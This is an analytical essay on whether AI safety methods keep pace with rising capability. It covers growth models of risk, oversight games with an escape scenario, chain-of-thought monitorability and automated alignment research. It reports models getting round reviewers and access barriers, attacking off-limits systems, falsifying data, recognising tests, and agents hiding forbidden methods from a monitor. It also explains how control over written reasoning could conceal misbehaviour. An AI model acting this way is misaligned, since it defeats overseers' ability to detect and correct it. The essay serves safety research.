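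In the baseline case, doubling only the capability rate leaves safety at about 3.5 when capability reaches 20. The developers miss the fixed threshold by 1 unit and meet the logarithmic requirement with only 0.1 to spare. According to the paper, competition also gives companies a reason to move people and AI systems from safety to capability, which would lower b and raise a. The same AI systems could therefore leave a company with a comfortable margin or none, depending on whether they work on safety or capability.

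### Risk in growth economics

Economists have studied a similar problem for dangerous technology in general. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, assumed that the hazard rises with consumption, because people's consumption depends on risky technologies, and falls with what they spend on safety:

hazard = k × consumption^ε / safety^β

Here k is a constant, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly safety spending lowers it. To hold the hazard constant, safety has to grow in proportion to consumption raised to the power ε/β, so the required level of safety keeps rising as consumption grows. A hundredfold rise in consumption requires a tenfold rise in safety if ε is half of β, and a ten-thousandfold rise if ε is twice β.

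Aschenbrenner first considered a society that gives a fixed share of its workers and scientists to safety. Consumption and safety then grow equally fast in the long run. The hazard falls towards zero if ε is less than β, settles at a constant if they are equal, and grows without limit if ε is greater. When both sectors double in size, the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ε − β). With ε = 1 and β = 1.5 it falls by 29 per cent, and with the two values swapped it rises by 41 per cent. Whether the hazard falls when safety keeps pace with consumption therefore depends on the exponents.

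A society that accepts the same small risk of catastrophe every year will eventually have one, even if it always meets that standard. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, people have about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand years, and their chance keeps falling after that. Civilisation has a real prospect of lasting only if the annual risk eventually falls fast enough for its sum over all future years to stay finite.

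Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, revised the model. They made the hazard depend directly on the level of technology, A, and on the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, x. People give up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or by banning risky products:

hazard = k × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

An α above zero means that better technology raises the hazard if policy stays the same, and a β above 1 means that safety efforts have diminishing returns. The crucial condition is that β is greater than α, because people can then become safer as technology advances without consuming less than they already do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner used α = 1 and β = 2 in a simulation. With those values, if technology doubles and people keep consuming the same share, the hazard doubles. If they keep their consumption at its old level and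 devote the whole gain to safety, the share they consume, x, halves and so does the hazard. With the exponents swapped, the hazard would double even if they devoted the whole gain to safety. When β is no greater than α, a catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner also regard as an end of civilisation.

Survival also depends on people's choices. In the model, people choose well for themselves but may care little about the distant future. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters relatively more. If this shift is strong enough, the hazard rises at first and then falls towards zero. This resembles the peak in Cotton-Barratt's account, except that there the safety tax is what rises and eventually falls. In this model, the share of resources going to safety keeps rising towards 100 per cent. Consumption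 still grows, because technology advances faster than the share of resources consumed declines.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also add up risk by technology level instead of by date, and get a more hopeful result than the cancellation alone suggests. Equal acceleration leaves the hazard at each level unchanged, but people spend less time at that level. A stage with a hazard of 1 per cent a month carries a total risk of about 11 per cent if it lasts a year and about 6 per cent if it lasts six months. Their simulation starts from a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year and a 65 per cent chance of long-run survival, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Clancy (2024) explains in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that faster growth can mean more risk each year but fewer years of risk, if people soon become rich enough to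 spend heavily on safety.

This result holds only if progress is balanced, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out with an example in which the hazard is technology multiplied by a second factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. The second factor stands for safety tools and policies that improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total risk is finite and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Slow human work has a similar effect in the AI example, but it only lowers the safety level and does not make catastrophe certain.

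Clancy describes how this could happen. A philanthropist pays for reforms that make science faster, and a discovery that lets individuals engineer bioweapons arrives sooner. AI might have produced defences against those weapons, but AI companies work mostly outside the academic system that the reforms affect, so the defences come no sooner. Faster science then puts people at risk during years when they would otherwise have been safe.

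Speed may also be dangerous in itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a hazard that grows with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If progress becomes twice as fast and policy stays the same, people spend half as long at each level of technology, but the hazard there is 2^ζ times as high. The total risk is unchanged when ζ is 1, as when each new technology carries its own fixed chance of disaster. It rises when ζ is above 1, which could happen if companies released each new AI system before anybody had learned from the last one. With good policy, people respond to the extra danger by spending more on safety, so acceleration can lower the total risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1. This works best for protection that covers many risks. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases costs the same however many laboratories there are, whereas every laboratory needs its own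 safety equipment. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concluded that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may be high, which still leaves open the possibility that progress is too fast.

Compounding feedback casts most doubt on the assumption that people adjust their safety spending at once. In the simulation, technology grows by 2 per cent a year, and the model's formulas imply that in the long run the share of possible output people consume has to fall by about 1.2 per cent a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) suggests that output could grow at rates approaching 20 to 30 per cent a year after full automation. If technology in the model grew by 25 per cent a year, the share would have to fall by about 15 per cent a year. People could afford this, since their consumption would still grow by about 10 per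 cent a year. But if a legislature took two years to pass a safety law, technology would be more than 50 per cent more advanced by the time the law passed than when work on it began.

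## Does the requirement rise? Evidence from oversight and alignment tests

The growth calculations all depend on the slope of the requirement curve, which nobody has measured directly. But researchers can check whether a safety method works less well on more capable systems. If it does, developers need better methods to stay equally safe, and the requirement rises.

A newer model can do worse on a safety test for three reasons. Its greater capability may make the problem harder, the test may be better at finding faults that older models also had, or the developer may have put less effort into safety. Only the first reason is evidence that the requirement rises. Researchers can rule out the second by giving both models the same test, but to rule out the third they need to know how much safety work went into each model.

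### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how well weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it, and had language models of different abilities play both parts. Each model got one Elo rating as an overseer and another as the system being overseen. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning:

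chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((system's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

The overseer wins half its games against an equally rated opponent, about 24 per cent if its rating is 200 points lower, and about 9 per cent if it is 400 points lower.

The researchers compared these ratings with general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. They expected skill at any game to stay flat while models were too weak to play properly, rise in a straight line as general ability increased, and flatten again once models played as well as possible. They found this pattern in a simple counting game, where further ability stopped helping once models had discovered the best strategy.

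They then studied four games that resemble real oversight. In Debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a third judges which is right. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden opponent who is eliminating them one by one. In Backdoor Code, one model plants a flaw in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third decides what happens.

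| Game | Overseen system's skill as general ability rises | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Stays flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises steeply | Rises slightly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stays mostly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

The last column estimates how often oversight would succeed if the system were 400 points ahead of its first overseer in general ability. The rates fall further for stronger systems. Debate's rate overstates how well it works, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Engels and colleagues contrasted these rates with nuclear power, where American regulators want the chance of reactor core damage to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year.

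### How steeply the requirement rises in the games

A low success rate shows that the overseer isn't good enough at that gap, but not whether the requirement rises. That depends on how fast each side improves. Suppose each point of general ability adds m_H points to a system's skill at getting past oversight, and m_G points to an overseer's skill at stopping it. For each point of general ability that the system gains, the overseer then has to gain this many points to keep the same chance of winning:

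slope of the requirement = m_H / m_G

Here the safety level is the general ability of the best overseer people can trust. In Debate and Wargames, the slope is close to zero because stronger systems were hardly better at getting past the overseer. Weak monitors usually lose at Wargames, but mostly because they are weak. In Mafia, the slope is between 0 and 1, so overseers have to improve, but more slowly than the systems they oversee.

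The slope is above 1 only in Backdoor Code, where overseers therefore have to improve faster than the systems. But stronger models were no better at hiding a working flaw from the inspector; they were just more likely to produce one.

The upper plateau could stop the requirement from rising, which would make it a fixed threshold in the model. Once a system plays as well as possible, more ability gives it no further advantage, so an overseer that can handle it needs no more improvement. But if the overseer reaches its own plateau while the system is still improving, a more capable overseer won't help and people will need another method. When Engels and colleagues estimated the success rates for the four games, they assumed that neither side reached a plateau.

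The researchers gave many models the same games, so improvements in the tests can't explain the differences between the models' results. Differences in safety effort probably matter less than usual because the researchers told the models to misbehave, although Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames. The games are therefore fairly good evidence that in some tasks oversight gets harder as capability rises, while in others it gets barely any harder.

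### Chains of overseers

The success rates allow for a chain of overseers like the one in joshc's plan, where each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. Each step is easier than overseeing the strongest system directly, but every step has to succeed.

Whether the chain helps depends on which side has the advantage when both are equally capable. The table applies the researchers' formula to invented figures, in which the final system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability and each point of general ability adds one point to both kinds of skill.

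| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 48% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 92% |

When neither side has an advantage, even a tiny step succeeds less than half the time, so adding steps makes the chain less likely to succeed. When the overseer has a 400-point advantage, two steps are better than one, but five are too many. Engels and colleagues likewise found that a single step was best when the game favoured the system, and that longer chains could help a great deal when it favoured the overseer. People who plan to rely on a chain therefore need tasks where catching misbehaviour is much easier than getting away with it.

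The researchers played only single steps and calculated the results for chains. They treated the steps as independent, although one undetected failure could corrupt every later step. They also assumed that a system is fit to oversee the next one if its own overseer beats it, but catching a flaw that a model planted in a program doesn't make that model trustworthy.

The games are much simpler than real oversight. The planted flaws were often obvious to people, and pretending to escape from a company is very different from doing it. The models misbehaved because they were told to, so the results show their ability to misbehave rather than their inclination.

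Overman and Bayati (2026) had more success with weak overseers in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. The overseers kept a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent close to a violation rate the researchers had chosen in advance. The method depends on detecting violations, because it becomes stricter when it detects one.

### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

Newer evidence comes from AI companies' reports on their own models. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models write out their reasoning step by step, in a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI uses other AI models to check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and Astra's was less likely to contain them.

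OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning that often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of equal length, the difference between the models mostly disappeared at longer lengths, though it remained in two tests. Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of the tasks it can do this way may have grown about tenfold.

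Astra also has more control over how it writes its reasoning. OpenAI gave its models problems and told them how their reasoning should look. When the chains of thought were about 1,000 tokens long (tokens are words or parts of words), Astra followed the instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model with this much control might keep signs of misbehaviour out of its reasoning.

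OpenAI compared the models on the same tests, so a better test can't explain the decline. Less effort is not an obvious explanation either, since OpenAI has made keeping chains of thought useful for monitoring a core research goal and extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. The company was still investigating why Astra had gained more control, but found that the change went together with Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning. This suggests that the problem has become harder, though the comparison covers too few models to be conclusive.

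Design choices could also make reasoning harder to monitor. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the work can happen without appearing in text. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read their models' reasoning. OpenAI was quite confident that changes in architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Developers can avoid a design that makes a model harder to monitor if they accept a less efficient model, but they can only avoid a loss of monitorability that comes from capability itself if they stop making models more capable.

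The decline looks like transfer loss, since a method that worked on Sol works less well on Astra. But monitors given only the models' actions, without their reasoning, worked better on Astra than on Sol. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage in a test, a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions, which flagged anything suspicious, missed almost nothing. OpenAI's regular monitoring system was less reliable at treating the sabotage as urgent.

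OpenAI expects that if later models show similar declines, it will soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It promised not to let monitoring deteriorate beyond some limit unless it found new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations.

### But Astra misbehaved less

OpenAI also found that Astra behaved much better than Sol on most of its alignment tests. OpenAI developed several of these tests after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have trained on them.

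| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked off-limits systems during very hard cyber tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused unintended harm in simulated office work, without extra instructions | 18.8% | 3.4% |

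OpenAI designed the test with off-limits systems after the attack on Hugging Face. Sol's rate of 55.4 per cent on this test shows that a better test can make an unchanged model look worse. Astra's rate on the same test was zero, so its advantage over Sol is real under those conditions.

In a larger comparison, OpenAI had each model continue 54,218 tasks from its employees' past work. It flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's attempts and 34 of Astra's. But its monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, and Astra's reveals less. If the monitor caught 90 per cent of Sol's serious misbehaviour, the 73 flags would represent about 81 cases. If it caught only 42 per cent of Astra's, the 34 flags would also represent about 81 cases, and Astra would be no better. Such a large drop in the detection rate seems unlikely, and several results in the table depend on what the models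 did, not what they wrote. Still, developers can't assume that misbehaviour fell as much as the flags did unless they know how many cases the monitor missed.

Astra's reasoning also showed signs of test awareness in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol's. When OpenAI excluded all such tasks, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for deception, was more cautious. It gave Astra and Sol a simulated research task, in which Astra falsified data in 0.17 per cent of runs and Sol in 36 per cent. But in Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples, up from 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

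The AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated cyber tasks where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this influenced its behavior.

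Astra's better behaviour is good evidence against the idea that more capable models must misbehave more. It doesn't show that the requirement has stopped rising, because OpenAI also changed its alignment training, including the data it used and how it graded the model's work. A company that kept pace with a rising requirement would get the same result. To separate the effect of capability from that of training, researchers would have to give models of different capability the same safety training and compare how they behave.

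### Anthropic's risk rating

Anthropic assesses the overall risk that its models will cause serious harm by acting against people's intentions. Its *2025 pilot risk report* rated this risk very low, but not completely negligible, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating.

After that, the risk rose within the "very low" category. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the risk higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated it higher than for any model before Claude Mythos Preview, a highly capable model from earlier in the year.

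Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in August. The new rating first appeared with a model release on 1 September, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released three weeks later, left the rating unchanged. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 therefore have different ratings, but Opus 5.5 did not cause the change.

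Anthropic's reason was that it had become less certain after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, when it had mistakenly left models connected to the internet. The incidents revealed something about existing models, so this change is closer to the effect of a better test than of a harder problem. Careless test preparation also played a part. Neither "low" nor "very low" has a number attached, so outsiders can't tell how far the estimated risk moved.

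The earlier rise in the rating is better evidence that capability affects risk, but Anthropic's method partly builds in that link. Anthropic left the rating unchanged for Opus 5 because the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, its alignment properties were no more worrying, and it showed no ability to act covertly that would reduce confidence in the assessment. By this reasoning, a more capable model could receive a worse rating even if it behaved just as well. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.8* that alignment techniques were improving but capabilities were improving faster, so the risk was rising. The ratings fit his view, but they are Anthropic's judgement of how capability affects risk, not an independent measurement.

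The August report's case starts from the claim that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. Such a claim gets harder to defend as models improve. The report acknowledges that these abilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, and that capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models get larger.

Anthropic used to test its models on a set of research tasks, because a model that failed them could not be capable enough to greatly speed up AI research. Opus 5 beat the best human results on all but two of the tasks, so Anthropic no longer relies on them. It now relies mainly on its staff's experience that the model is not close to replacing them, along with measurements of how fast its research is going. This is direct evidence that one part of the safety requirement has risen with capability, because the company needs new evidence to support the same conclusion.

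### Better scores and a worse rating

Anthropic's models did better on alignment tests while the company's overall rating got worse. When Anthropic released Opus 5, the model had the best results so far on an automated audit of model behaviour. Two months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that Opus 5.5 did better still. It was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go beyond its permissions. Anthropic had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents to its tests, which should have made faults easier to find.

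Opus 5.5 did not improve on everything. In tests of its behaviour as an agent, without the extra safeguards Anthropic normally uses, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Opus 5 tried to get round restrictions or gain access illegitimately in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses Anthropic monitored inside the company, about as often as Mythos 5.

A model can score well and still get a worse rating because the tests measure behaviour only in situations Anthropic has thought of, while the rating must also account for what the tests miss. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* questions whether the scores measure alignment well even in the situations the tests cover, because models may recognise the tests and the AI judges are very similar to the models they grade. Its criticism is that some of Anthropic's reassurance goes beyond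 the company's evidence, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

Greater capability could make safety harder to establish, for instance by helping models recognise tests, but test recognition doesn't increase with every new model. Opus 5 showed more signs of it than Anthropic would expect from an ordinary model, but fewer than some other recent models. Anthropic tried to reduce the problem by building tests from real sessions and its own code.

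### Looking inside the model

If written reasoning and behaviour in tests become less informative, developers could rely more on interpretability. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes using interpretability methods in an alignment assessment. In that assessment, the model's overall rate of misbehaviour was comparable to that of Opus 4.5, which is another case of a more capable model behaving no worse.

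By July, Anthropic was also using a simple form of the approach on every request to Opus 5. A probe checks the model's internal activity for signs of harmful cyber requests and passes suspicious ones to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block them. OpenAI is investigating methods that read internal activity as an alternative to monitoring Astra's written reasoning.

These uses fall well short of the reliable brain scan that Amodei hoped for. Developers can build a probe for cyber misuse because they can describe it and find examples of it, but a hidden goal may be something nobody has thought to look for. Still, internal methods could keep working where chain-of-thought monitoring fails, because they don't require a model to write down its reasoning.

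## Does AI speed up safety research as much as capability research?

Developers increasingly expect AI to find the new safety methods that more capable systems may need. This protects the margin only if b/a, the safety gained per unit of capability, stays high enough. That depends largely on how much AI helps safety research compared with capability research.

### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

Carlsmith's "AI for AI safety" describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help build more capable systems, which help build the next ones. In the safety loop, developers use the systems they can already run safely to improve safety methods, risk evaluation and capability restraint. They can then safely run more capable systems, which can improve safety further. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it. Carlsmith expected capability to escape control quickly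 if AI did most of the capability research while people still had to do most of the safety research, at least if alignment is fairly hard and nobody holds development back.

His safety loop includes more than alignment research. AI could fix security holes, watch for rogue systems or help rival companies negotiate agreements they can verify. Some of this work lowers the requirement instead of raising the safety level, because a rogue AI can do less damage in a well-defended world.

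Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is the range of capability in which AI can radically improve safety but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Suppose the range runs from C = 20 to C = 30. If capability grows by 10 units a year, developers have a year in this range. If capability grows by 40 units a year, they have three months. Better precautions could move the upper end to 35. Above the range, people would have to rely on AI systems choosing not to take control.

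He was not sure that people would benefit from a sweet spot. Development might pass through it too quickly, or AI might become dangerous before it becomes useful enough. People might also fail to get good safety work out of systems that can do it.

Some of his other worries are directly about b/a. The abilities needed for safety research may arrive much later than those needed for capability research. Scheming systems might also sabotage safety research while working honestly on capability, which would lower b without changing a.

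### The claim that there is no safety loop

A MIRI staff member who debated Greenblatt under *The Problem* denied that a safety loop exists in the same sense as the capability loop. They saw no reason to think that AI is as useful for safety research as for capability research, or that much less safety work remains than the capability work needed to reach superintelligence. They also argued that companies' incentives don't favour safety. They concluded that safety research is at a permanent disadvantage, which advances in capability will probably increase, and that a halt is by far the most plausible way for safety to gain ground.

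They worried that people had already lost many of the technical means of changing course, and that more capable AI would not make it easier to get them back. They did not assume very fast progress. Greenblatt was more hopeful, partly because he thought people might have at least six months to a year with AI that was very helpful for safety work.

A better AI directly speeds up the search for the next one, whereas a better safety method only lets people use more capable systems safely and doesn't make AI better at safety research. Carlsmith noted that the safety loop therefore stalls if developers stop increasing capability, because safety researchers then get no better assistants.

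But b/a can stay high without a separate safety loop, as long as each new model speeds up both kinds of research equally. The objection therefore depends on the claim that AI helps safety research less than capability research. The staff member gave reasons to doubt that AI helps both equally, but no measurements.

### Clear measures of success

The main reason to expect AI to speed up capability research more than safety research is that capability researchers can usually tell sooner whether they have succeeded. If an AI proposes a way to train a model with less computing power, a test can show within hours whether it works, so an AI can try hundreds of such ideas and keep the best. But if an AI proposes a way to stop a model from deceiving people, a good test result may mean only that the model has learned to recognise the test.

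Cotton-Barratt has replied that this advantage may fade. It could do so if capability researchers use up the problems where progress is easy to measure. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. They show how this can make growth speed up and then stall. Suppose two necessary steps in training a model each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only the second. Cutting its cost tenfold reduces the total from $100 million to $55 million. Another tenfold cut saves only $4.5 million more, and the first step still costs $50 million.

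Safety research can stall in the same way if AI fixes only the faults that can be measured and leaves the rest to people. Capability research would lose its advantage only if hard-to-measure work slowed it at least as much as it slows safety research, or if safety researchers found better measures. Systems could become dangerous before either happens.

### Evidence on capability research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. At level 3, AI does large pieces of work under close human direction. At level 4, it leads, doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works without people. Raj reported in *AI is now building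 AI* that Claude led under 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5.

Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. A bias in how Claude judges its own contribution could therefore affect the result.

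Even a perfectly accurate index of who does the work would not measure how fast research goes. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of researchers' time. If Claude finished them instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or lower, because people have to check what it produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review had become the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code.

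In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. This counts against the most dramatic accounts of 2026, but a smaller acceleration can still matter. In the earlier example, where AI can't speed up 40 per cent of safety work, developers miss the fixed threshold if the speed-up is more than about 1.7 times.

Surveys of staff are weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that relied on a staff survey, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

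Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. Progress sustains its own acceleration if this product is greater than 1:

return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from algorithms > 1

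The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that both triple every year, which makes the return 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and previous studies estimated the last factor at about 6.5. The middle factor then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make AI research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

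Cunningham and colleagues estimated from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. That makes the product about 0.6, which is too low for a self-sustaining acceleration, although they think the gain has been rising.

The result depends heavily on its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. If research effort still only triples, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the necessary gain falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But research effort may also be growing faster, which would raise the necessary gain. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues describe their calculation as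 very rough, and it is more useful for identifying which numbers matter than for settling whether the loop sustains itself.

Their model also allows for a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets much better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. If safety research depends on broader judgement, a narrow acceleration would raise a by more than b. But if AI's danger also comes from broad ability, the requirement might rise more slowly too. This offers little reassurance about dangers such as cyber attacks, where an AI can easily check whether it has succeeded.

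### Evidence on safety research

The best evidence that AI can speed up safety research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, researchers at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of California, Berkeley asked AI agents to find training methods that would correct ten known faults in small language models.

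| Fault | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised to defeat its safeguards |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
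| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, choose a method and write a short paper describing it before seeing any results. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the outcome, and all five agents could see the result before their next attempt. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on test questions.

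Chen and colleagues scored a method on each test by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. They combined the scores from three to five tests per fault with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on the third scored zero, while one that closed 40 per cent on all three scored 40 per cent. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

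For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains largely held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

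Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. The comparison is good evidence that agents can cheaply search many methods, but it doesn't show how much faster they are than people who can also run experiments.

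In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This resembles one step in the handover. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the model's results on the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only the ten known faults.

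Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, though in some they tried to hide forbidden methods from the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported result. More determined cheating might be harder to catch. The study also did not test whether the improvements last through long further training on other tasks.

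Researchers already knew how to measure the faults in the study. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have nothing to work towards when a fault is new or so rare that nobody has built a test for it. Other faults may appear only after an AI has worked for days, so each experiment would take much longer than 30 minutes. They accept that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

Research that is hard to check could also go wrong without anyone noticing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this could happen even if the AIs doing the research aren't scheming. Alignment research includes vague tasks on which both people and AI make systematic mistakes, so a company could become confident in a system it has failed to align. Suppose capability grows by 10 units and the safety requirement by 5, while the AIs report 6 units of new safety knowledge.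 The company believes its safety margin has grown by 1 unit. If 30 per cent of the new knowledge is wrong, the real gain is 4.2 units and the margin has shrunk by 0.8.

### Why these figures do not give a ratio

The capability and safety results don't show which kind of research AI helps more, because they measure different things. Anthropic's index measures shares of tasks, Cunningham and colleagues estimate productivity per point of capability, and Chen and colleagues measure how much of a gap on certain tests a method closes, so a ratio between any two of these has no clear meaning. Anthropic's index also covers AI research as a whole, so it can't show whether Claude leads more of the capability work or more of the safety work.

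Anthropic does publish one figure for safety alone, its share of computing power. In one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the portion used by AI-driven research. Greenblatt's thought experiment gave safety 20 per cent of the company's resources. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* noted that Anthropic considers its figures conservative, and that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. These shares also don't measure how fast safety research progresses, because a company could learn little more from twice the computing power, or much more from the same amount.

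Most of the evidence comes from companies that have a stake in what it shows. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, found that the existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast automated AI research, and that it comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic has promised to let independent evaluators monitor its main measurements, which would make them easier to trust but would not fix the mismatch in units.

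The problems used in these comparisons favour safety research. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults with good tests, where AI should be most useful. If AI makes that kind of work ten times as fast but barely helps with finding unknown faults, its effect on safety research as a whole could be small.

### What a matched measurement would look like

A fair test would compare the two kinds of research in the same company, over the same period and with the same AI models. The company could list its planned safety and capability projects, then randomly give some teams of each kind its newest model and others an older one. Teams working on the same kind of project would get equal computing power, and independent judges would decide when each project had met a goal set in advance.

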